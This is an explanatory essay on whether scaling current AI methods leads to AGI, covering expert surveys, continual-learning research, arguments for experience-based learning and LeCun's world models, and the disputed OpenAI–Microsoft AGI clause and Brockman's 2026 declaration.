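In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, published a survey of its community as part of a report on the future of AI research. According to the think tank Brookings, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the same about scaling up language models.

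Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67 percent worked mainly in universities, 19 percent worked in corporate research and about 20 percent were students. Respondents could skip topics. Only about 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76 percent may also come from fewer than 475 people. Few respondents are likely to have seen the companies' unpublished results, but most had less money at stake than the executives who disagreed with them.

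Many respondents shared Marcus's interest in symbolic methods. Sixty-two percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

The survey predates the current generation of agents. AAAI prepared its report between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when the first reasoning models were new. The question also covered all "current AI approaches", not just language models, and respondents had to decide for themselves what AGI meant. A respondent using Google DeepMind's definition could reasonably answer "unlikely" and still expect scaling to automate most office work.

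Another 2025 survey asked experts how likely particular events were, which makes their answers easier to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Many experts evidently expected much slower progress in mathematics, although a single event cannot prove a 30 percent forecast wrong. According to the same review, surveys of this kind may attract people who are optimistic about AI, and changing the wording can produce very different answers.

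### Which predictions have held up

The clearest failure is the claim that pretraining would yield no further gains. Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the scaling of pretraining had "stalled out". This fairly described the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed. But in 2026 those scores fell steeply, which the company attributed to long-term research and investment in computing power.

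Recent results also count against sceptics who expected models to fail at anything unfamiliar. The leading models learned games they had never seen, and one model applied a mathematician's trick to problems where he had not used it. The gap between test scores and useful work, which puzzled Sutskever, has narrowed too. When he was interviewed, the best agent could complete about one in 40 freelance projects, and a year later the best system completed two in five.

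Mathematics offers some support for Marcus's view, because the most reliable AI proofs come from combining a neural network with Lean, a symbolic program. However, the model behind OpenAI's October release could evidently judge most of its own arguments without Lean.

The critics were right that abilities would remain uneven. In November 2026, the best models still answered easy questions less consistently than expected from their average scores. Claude Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on an unfamiliar combination of game rules. Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning is only a minimal share of the research work people give to agents at OpenAI.

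Sutskever's main claim is harder to test. He predicted that models would keep improving but still lack something, which fits almost any result short of AGI. His prediction would be wrong if scaling alone produced a system that learned a new job as quickly and reliably as a capable teenager. He estimated that a system with this ability was at least five years away, so its absence in 2026 is little evidence either way.

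Pachocki's statement that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others supports part of the critics' case. It fits Sutskever's explanation of why models do so well on tests. It also means that the strongest evidence for scaling comes from the kinds of work where progress is fastest, because those are the easiest to test.

But skills that improve more slowly can still improve a lot. Suppose that, on some scale, easily measured skills double every four months and the others double every twelve. After two years, the first group has grown 64-fold and the second fourfold. The gap has widened, as a critic could point out, but both groups have improved, and a supporter could argue that the slower one may soon be good enough for most jobs.

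A more important question is whether practice on easily measured tasks also improves performance on tasks that are hard to measure, and the evidence so far is mixed. METR finds that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score. But even the best model did little better than guessing at choosing between proposals for safety research. If the skills transfer, companies can keep training models on mathematics and code and expect better judgement to follow. Otherwise, they will have to find a way to reward each kind of judgement separately, or discover the better way of learning that Sutskever is looking for.

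### Limits of data, computing power and money

Even if scaling works in principle, it may become too expensive before it reaches AGI. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a network with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of its computing power. One with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and about 100 times the computing power. The supply of human-written text is limited, and Sutskever expects pretraining to run out of it.

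Reinforcement learning eases this shortage because the model produces its own attempts at tasks. Good tasks with a reliable way to score the results then become scarce, and Sutskever had heard that every major company employs teams to create them. Such tasks are easy to make for programming but much harder for management or nursing.

Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments in 2025. A few companies could spend ten times as much, but none could spend 10,000 times as much. Cheaper chips and more efficient methods let companies do more with the same budget, so progress could continue even after spending stops growing. But if costs stop falling, the returns that Ord describes would soon make further gains unaffordable.

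### What "current methods" means now

In 2023, scaling current methods mostly meant pretraining a larger network on more text. By late 2026, it also included reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools, saved notes and thousands of agents working together. A critic who said in 2023 that larger language models alone would not reach AGI might therefore have been right, even if a descendant of those models does.

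Pachocki uses the word "scaling" especially broadly. In the podcast interview that The Transcript Desk reproduced, he agreed that continual learning (acquiring and keeping new skills after training) is "the key", and said that OpenAI's current work was already aimed at it. Sutskever also considers continual learning important, but he expects it to require ideas that companies do not yet have. If OpenAI found a method that let a model learn from a month on the job, Pachocki could call it another discovery along the path of scaling, while Sutskever could call it the research breakthrough he thought was needed. Sutskever said that the line between scaling and simply using computers more productively had become ambiguous.

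Beyond their choice of words, the two men still disagree about where new ideas come from. Sutskever pointed out that researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any one experiment. In his view, a company needs some computing power to test an idea, but not the most in the world. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

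Pachocki observes that better algorithms tend to come from places with more computing power, but those places also hire more researchers, so the pattern doesn't show that computing power is the cause. It would be strong evidence against Pachocki's view if a small laboratory like Sutskever's found the missing method. If the method emerged only in very large training runs, it would be hard to argue that scale had been a distraction.

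## Does general intelligence need continual learning, experience or a model of the world?

Researchers who think current AI lacks something essential usually name one of three things: the ability to keep learning after training, learning from the results of its own actions instead of from human text, or an internal model of the physical world. The case for continual learning is the strongest, because released models still have no reliable way to turn months of work into lasting skill. Leading models already learn partly from the results of their actions. In 2026 they also solved the kind of unfamiliar problems that a leading advocate of world models had said AI could not solve, though in settings much simpler than everyday physical ones such as a kitchen.

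### Hassabis's list

In April 2026 Hassabis told the start-up investor Y Combinator that researchers still had to solve continual learning, memory and reasoning, and make AI more consistent, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The first two overlap, because he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning, as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* notes. Consistency is a separate problem. For example, the best models get some easy questions wrong in Humanity's First Exam.

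In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz quotes Hassabis as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". In an interview with Big Technology, Hassabis said AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" of this kind. He also wanted models to use their inputs more efficiently, without storing everything. Later in 2026 he shortened his estimate for AGI to two or three years, so he evidently expects these problems to be solved soon.

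### Why new training can erase old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training a model on whatever happens at work, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still affects large language models. The same parameters serve many skills at once, so changing them to reduce the error on the current examples can damage other skills.

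A network with two parameters, a and b, is enough to show the effect. Suppose it computes a × x + b × y and has learned a = 1 and b = 1. When x and y are both 1, it correctly gives 2. A developer then trains it on a new case, x = 1 and y = 0, where the answer should be 3. Because y is 0, b does not affect the error, so training changes only a, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new case right but answers 4 to the old one. The values a = 3 and b = −1 would have fitted both cases, but training did not reach them because the old case was no longer in the data.

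IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, which in this case would lead training to a = 3 and b = −1. Regularisation limits how far training can move the parameters that matter most to old skills, as in a method DeepMind published in 2017. The third kind adds new parameters for new skills. The drawbacks are that replay repeats old training, protecting old parameters leaves less room for new skills, and adding parameters makes the model ever larger.

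### Long inputs and notes as substitutes

A model can also learn from its input without changing any parameters. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimistic case for this. Employers often say that new staff are not worth their cost for the first six months. If that six months of experience fitted into a model's input, the model might not need to update its parameters. Models learn far less from each training example than people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the important measure is how quickly the model learns within a session, which has been improving.

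Over six months, or 125 working days, someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 9 million words, which is well over 10 million tokens. The model also has to find the relevant parts and connect them, and a record of experience is not the same as skill. ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence on how well notes work over a much shorter period. GPT-6 Astra lost much of its score when it had to rely on its own notes. Claude Fable 5.2 later lost less, so models are getting better at this.

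Researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. In June 2025 Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. He thinks a heavily commercial company like OpenAI can no longer do the fundamental research that continual learning requires, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. But Pachocki says OpenAI's work is already aimed at continual learning.

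### Nested Learning and its successor

Google's best-known attempt at continual learning, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few minutes but forms no new long-term memories. The parts of a standard language model likewise update at two extreme speeds. One part takes in every new token but keeps nothing after the session, and the rest never changes once training ends.

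Behrouz and colleagues add intermediate update speeds, using a chain of blocks that update their parameters at different intervals, for example every few hundred tokens for one block and every few thousand for another. The fast blocks adapt to the current input while the slow ones keep lasting information. If a fast block loses something, the model can partly recover it from a slower one.

They built a model called Hope on this principle. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0 percent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard transformer and 56.8 for Titans, an earlier Google design. Hope was much worse than the transformer at exact recall, because it compresses what it reads and loses details. When the researchers hid several items in a text of 16,000 tokens and asked for one of them, the transformer found it 61.4 percent of the time and Hope 14.8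 percent. A version of Hope that kept the transformer's direct access to earlier text scored 60.8 percent on the same test, so the two kinds of memory can be combined.

The more relevant test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not been trained on. The models learned one and then the other, then had to translate both into English. A model that relied only on its input lost most of what it had gained. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as a standard model that had learned each language separately. Still, the researchers write that they have not "solved" forgetting in general. They regard it as a natural result of limited capacity, since a network has to discard some information to make room for more.

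Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, went further by giving the model time to process what it had learned. In the first stage of "sleep", the model activates spare parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster parts have learned. In the second, called "dreaming", it writes its own practice material about the new knowledge and trains on it. To test this, they had models study passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages again.

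| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier self-training method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary further training achieved almost nothing, which helps explain why companies do not simply train their models on each day's work. Most of the gain came from dreaming, and the improvement over SEAL was only two or three points. Even the best version wrongly answered more than half the questions about passages it had just studied. The consolidation stage also raised a small model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam from 73.8 to 79.2 percent, but its score on the 2025 exam rose only from 68.1 to 69.0 percent.

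These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none tested whether a model gets better at a job over several months. In June 2026, halfway through the year in which Douglas had expected a solution, the researchers still described language models as largely static after release.

A working method for continual learning would create another difficulty. Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, points out that companies trust a model partly because its parameters stay the same, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each customer. Its developer would have to repeat safety tests on thousands of diverging copies or find a way to limit what they could learn.

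### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who was central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are more concerned with where a system's knowledge comes from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can produce competence in many fields but probably cannot take a system far beyond human ability. New theorems and inventions are not in existing text, and AI developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model.

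Silver and Sutton also object to training that rewards whatever human raters approve of, because raters who judge a plan before anyone has tried it can't reward a strategy whose value they don't see. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the agent acts.

Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant. At present, training might reward such a system for writing a fitness plan that looks sensible to an expert. Theirs would be connected to the user's watch for months, and its reward would combine measurements such as resting heart rate, sleep and activity. It would predict how each suggestion was likely to affect those measurements, then correct its predictions when they turned out wrong. An assistant rewarded only for step counts might tell someone with a sprained ankle to go for a walk. Silver and Sutton would therefore let the user's reports of satisfaction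 adjust how the system chooses and weighs the measurements, so that a small amount of human feedback guides a lot of learning from experience.

The main evidence in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton do not think agents that learn this way require a new scientific breakthrough, because they consider today's technology powerful enough with the right algorithms.

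Sutton is now more critical of language models. He has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and the two founders call synthetic training data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance will be an approximation that needs constant correction. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

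Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first funding round in European history, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Four of the six co-founders he later brought in had worked with him at DeepMind. Silver wants to build a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. The company does not appear to have published any research results yet, so its funding shows only that investors trust his record.

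### How much of this current training already does

Reasoning models already learn from grounded rewards when they practise mathematics and programming, where a program rather than a human rater checks the result. Patel says the laboratories are mainly betting that training models on millions of such tasks will teach them general skills, such as working for weeks on an open-ended problem.

Current training differs from Silver and Sutton's plan mainly in that it ends before the model goes on sale. During training, the model practises in separate attempts at tasks its developers have chosen. If its advice to a customer turns out badly three months after the sale, that outcome does not change the model. For work without a clear test of success, developers also still rely on human preferences or another model's judgement.

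Patel gives a practical reason for this. A task needs a checkable result, and it must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it many times in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task at once. But Amazon would block them if they all practised buying things on its real website, so developers have to build imitation websites. Training the health assistant is harder still, because if each fitness plan takes three months to show results, a thousand attempts with one user would take 250 years. A company could learn from thousands of users at once, but they would differ in age, illness and willingness to follow advice, which makes it harder to tell what effect the plan had.

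In 2026, models trained partly by reinforcement learning proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which supports Silver and Sutton's claim that models can go beyond what people have written. But those models had first learned from an enormous amount of human text, which fits less well with Sutton's low opinion of language models. AlphaProof also began with human proofs. And OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, the year after Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was slowing.

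### Why LeCun objects to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which launched in Paris in January 2026. He thinks language models are the wrong starting point for human-level AI because they learn from text, which is much simpler than the physical world. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) estimates that a large model trains on about 90 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 110 trillion bytes.

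The comparison is striking but crude. Most of those bytes contain little new information, because what a person sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next. People born blind also develop general intelligence without any visual data.

LeCun's technical argument is stronger. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because tokens come from a fixed list, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. The older alternative was to train a network to predict the brightness of each pixel and penalise its squared error. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a picture has one pixel for each place, with 1 for the ball and 0 for empty floor. A network that always predicts "left" has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. A network that predicts 0.5 for both pixels always has an error of 0.25 + 0.25, or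 0.5. Training therefore favours predicting two half-visible balls, even though that never happens.

### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It does not try to draw the next frame. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers that summarises it, called a representation. Another, the predictor, takes the current representation and an action and predicts the next representation. Training reduces the distance between this prediction and what the encoder produces from the real next frame:

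error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the current frame, a is the action, y is the next frame, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. When a car's camera films a cyclist in front of a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A system that has to generate the next frame is penalized for every leaf it gets wrong. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the cyclist's position.

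If the encoder gave every frame the same list of numbers, the prediction would always be perfect but useless, because the numbers would contain no information about the frame. This failure is called collapse. One way to prevent it is to take the target from a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder. A newer method, SIGReg, spreads the representations of different frames evenly in every direction, so they cannot all be the same.

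The system can then plan. Given a picture of the goal, it predicts where various sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal. For a long task, LeCun wants several levels of prediction. Someone travelling from New York to Paris would plan at the top level to get to an airport, then at a lower level to find a taxi, and so on down to standing up from the desk.

Like LeCun, Silver and Sutton want agents with world models, but they would train them mainly by reinforcement learning. LeCun advises researchers to abandon that method in favor of planning, and to use it only to correct the system when a plan does not produce the predicted result.

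Video generators are the obvious counterexample to LeCun's argument about pixels. They avoid the blur by generating one possible future instead of averaging all of them, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 keeps a generated world consistent for a few minutes. LeCun still says that world models should not be simulators or video generators. The disagreement is partly about what world models are for. Genie creates environments for agents to practise in, so it has to render the scene, whereas a robot deciding how to lift a cup needs to predict the result quickly and doesn't need an image of it.

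### What JEPA systems have done

The best test of LeCun's argument is a 2025 study he cites, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, by Garrido and colleagues. They showed models pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, for example, an object might vanish behind a screen. A model that has learned how objects behave should make a larger prediction error on the impossible video. V-JEPA, an early JEPA for video, usually did. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could process video, performed closer to chance.

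Its successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from a million hours of video and a million images, all unlabeled. After researchers at Meta trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Meta reported success in 65 to 80 percent of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. That is impressive for so little robot data, but failing at least one attempt in five is too unreliable for everyday tasks such as clearing a table.

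AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM, and promises systems with lasting memory that can do new tasks without training. In his April lecture, LeCun also presented LeWorldModel, a JEPA from March 2026 that uses SIGReg and can plan with its predictions. But most of the evidence he showed came from work he and members of his team had done at Meta. AMI Labs does not appear to have published results on a difficult real-world task.

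### Do present systems fail where the critics expect?

If continual learning is what current models lack, a model should do well within a session but be no better at the same job months later. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that models do well within a session. Their parameters stay fixed between training runs, so any improvement during that time would have to come from something else, such as stored notes. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a current agent with a good file of notes improves over months as an employee would.

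If Silver and Sutton are right, models should be weakest where nobody can quickly measure the result of an action. The evidence mostly supports this. Models are still poor at judging proposals for safety research, and they have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where they get the most grounded rewards.

LeCun made the boldest predictions, and at least one of them has failed. In April 2026 he asked why AI systems could not use search to solve problems the first time they saw them, and said that agents built on language models had no way to predict the effects of their actions. By September, Astra was winning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed, which it could hardly have done without predicting what its moves would do. But those games use a small grid of coloured squares that a model can read almost like text, so they do not test his main claim, which is about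 noisy, continuous data such as video.

The evidence on that kind of data still supports his view. Most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam were visual. He also asked why AI could pass the bar exam but could not clear the dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager can. Fable 5.2's score on robot control does not resolve that question, because the robots were simulated. A fair test would have a robot clear a table full of dirty dishes, without practice, in a kitchen it had never seen.

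## Has AGI been reached, and who decides?

Nobody has the authority to decide whether AGI has arrived. For almost seven years, Microsoft's legal rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether it had, but the two companies removed that condition in April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was giving his own opinion when he said in September that AGI was here. Many of the people who disagreed with him meant something else by the term.

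### What Brockman said at the launch

At a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

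Brockman would not turn this into a formal declaration by OpenAI. When asked whether the company was making one, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack cited in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. Brockman now thinks AGI has come "in bits and pieces", in Forlini's paraphrase (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). He expects that in a few years people will date its arrival to about this time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. Nobody can check this forecast yet, because it is about what people will think in the future.

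His main evidence was Astra's ability to use a computer. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explains that companies used to write a separate connection for each program they wanted an AI system to operate. An agent that works from the screen, with a keyboard and mouse, can use any program a person can. This greatly increases the number of office tasks Astra can attempt, but not necessarily the number it can do well. OpenAI reported a success rate of 72.6 percent on one set of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

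Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, agreed that AGI had arrived with Astra. He had already announced AGI's arrival in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The same article describes OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as much more guarded in the essay he published around the launch.

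### What OpenAI's leaders said in August

A week before the launch, TIME published interviews with OpenAI's leaders. Mark Chen, who runs the company's research, estimated that it was about 80 percent of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. According to 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*, he meant an internal system and conceded that the company was not quite there yet.

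Chen's figure describes a distance to AGI rather than a probability, and nobody has defined the units. The remaining fifth could take longer than everything before it if it includes learning on the job and that turns out to be the hardest part. Brockman had also put the figure at 80 percent, during Elon Musk's legal battle with OpenAI. He explained, in techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". Computer use supplies much of that connection, so it makes sense that Astra changed his mind.

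The three leaders' views are harder to reconcile with one another. OpenAI was already demonstrating Astra to customers in early August, so Chen and Altman knew the model when TIME published their views. One of them thought the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI, the other expected it to reach AGI by December, and Brockman soon said AGI had arrived. They probably disagreed much more about how much AGI requires than about what Astra could do.

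Altman has changed his position on the term AGI several times. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). That same month he described GPT-5 as "generally intelligent" but said it lacked the ability to keep learning from what it encounters in use, which he thought AGI should have (The Star, 2025, *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates*). In October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher rather than look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

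Altman later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days afterwards, he said he had meant this spiritually, not literally, and that AGI still needed many "medium-sized breakthroughs", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Shortly before Astra's launch, he told the Sources podcast that AGI was poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here, or close. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* adds that he saw no significance in declaring AGI.

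### The contract that required an answer

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more precise definition of AGI because their partnership depended on it. Willison traces the arrangement to July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to focus on selling products, so it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

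The clause was meant to prevent one investor from controlling the most powerful technology. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would release it from its biggest commercial commitment, and gave Microsoft an equally good reason to dispute one. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in the Charter's definition would have left much room for legal dispute.

The Information later reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft, which could no longer lose its rights because of a scientific breakthrough alone. OpenAI would first have to show that its systems could make that much money.

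Profit is a bad measure of intelligence. If OpenAI built a system that could do everything a person can, but four competitors sold equally good ones, its profits might stay far below the $100 billion threshold. A chatbot no more intelligent than today's could meet the threshold by selling enough advertising.

The companies changed the procedure again in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Until it did, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, and OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

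OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from reaching AGI, but it now had to convince a panel of outside experts. Microsoft had an interest in the panel being strict. Because the research rights were limited to 2030, an early verdict that affected them became less valuable each year. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not disclose it, so it is unclear whether the experts would have examined OpenAI's models or its accounts. OpenAI does not appear to have asked the panel for a verdict.

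Since another amendment on April 27, 2026, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gains or loses anything under their contract if OpenAI says it has built AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the amendment, and argues that a once-testable claim has become a matter of mood. The amendment reduced OpenAI's financial reason to declare AGI, since a verified declaration would have ended its payments under the previous terms, although the timing looks suspicious. It also removed the requirement to prove the claim. If Brockman had made his statement in March, Microsoft would have wanted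 to know whether it was a declaration under the contract, but in September he could call it a personal view.

OpenAI still has commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $852 billion. Siegler sees no downside for OpenAI in using the word as marketing, but he thinks such announcements will add to the public backlash against AI.

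### Are shorter forecasts evidence?

Google DeepMind has not announced that AGI is here, but its leaders expect it within a few years.

| Who | When | Forecast | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | December 2025 | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 |
| Demis Hassabis | February 2026 | five to eight years | early 2031 to early 2034 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |
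| Shane Legg | since about 2011 | roughly even odds by 2028 | 2028 |
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | a system he would call AGI by the end of the year | December 2026 |

The dates Hassabis gave in December 2025 would have put AGI about four to nine years away by the following October, but by then he had brought the early end forward by about two years and the late end by about six. Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In a 2011 blog post he was already predicting human-level AI for around 2028, though he now attaches that date to "minimal AGI", the less demanding of his two standards. Hassabis expects AGI by his own, much stricter standard at almost the same time.

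A forecast is useful evidence if the forecaster knows something that other people do not. Hassabis sees unreleased models and the results of failed experiments, and he has kept the same demanding definition of AGI, so his forecasts can at least be compared with one another. But public results, such as the year's mathematical proofs, would probably also have made him more optimistic. A reader who has already taken those proofs into account would be counting them twice by treating the optimism they caused as new evidence.

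He also had reasons to sound optimistic that were unrelated to the evidence. Google was trying to catch up with its competitors, and heads of AI laboratories rarely tell investors that AGI has become more distant. The weight his forecast deserves depends on how likely he would have been to make it anyway. If an executive in his position would shorten his forecast 80 percent of the time if AGI were coming by 2030, and 50 percent of the time if it were not, then hearing the shorter forecast should raise a reader's estimate of AGI by 2030 from, say, 50 percent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why such a forecast deserves some weight, but not much.

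Legg's forecast has a different advantage, which is that he made it long before ChatGPT, when it sounded extreme, and did not adjust it to each new model. But one forecast that may turn out to be right is little evidence that he forecasts well. Altman's forecast is the weakest evidence of the three, because he alone will judge whether a system that outsiders may never see meets a standard he has not specified.

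### The argument that AGI is already here

Seven months before Brockman, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had made a more careful case than his. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that existing language models already had general intelligence. They think a general intelligence needs enough breadth and depth, but does not have to be perfect, master every field or work like a human mind. People are still considered generally intelligent even though no person is perfect or has mastered every field.

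They cited experiments in which language models had passed the Turing test, as well as the models' expert-level work in many subjects. They did not see the enormous amount of data that models need as a problem, because in their view how a system acquired an ability does not affect whether it has that ability. This contradicts François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn efficiently.

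Comparing models with individual people removes some bad objections, such as the claim that a model lacks general intelligence because it cannot match Einstein, when hardly anyone can. But current models also lack abilities that nearly everyone has, such as getting steadily better at a job over months.

Even people who agree that AGI is here disagree about which system was first. If the four are right, AGI arrived before Astra existed, and Brockman has the date wrong. Huang has given two dates. This disagreement would be odd if AGI were a sharp threshold, and Brockman himself called it a "blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

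### The argument that it is not

Walsh told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people could find trivial things that it fails at and an eight-year-old can do. The best models' lapses on Humanity's First Exam support him if AGI requires reliability, but he might be wrong if one correct answer in several tries is enough.

Astra also seems to fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work. On real freelance projects, Astra's results were acceptable only about a fifth of the time. Of the tests OpenAI runs, GDPval, which covers office work, comes closest to the Charter's definition, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval score for Astra in the launch announcement or the accompanying safety document. The omission does not mean that Astra did badly, since earlier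 models had already scored well, and Tech Trenches accepts that a high score would not have proved AGI. Still, a company that says it may have met this definition would be expected to show how well its system does such work.

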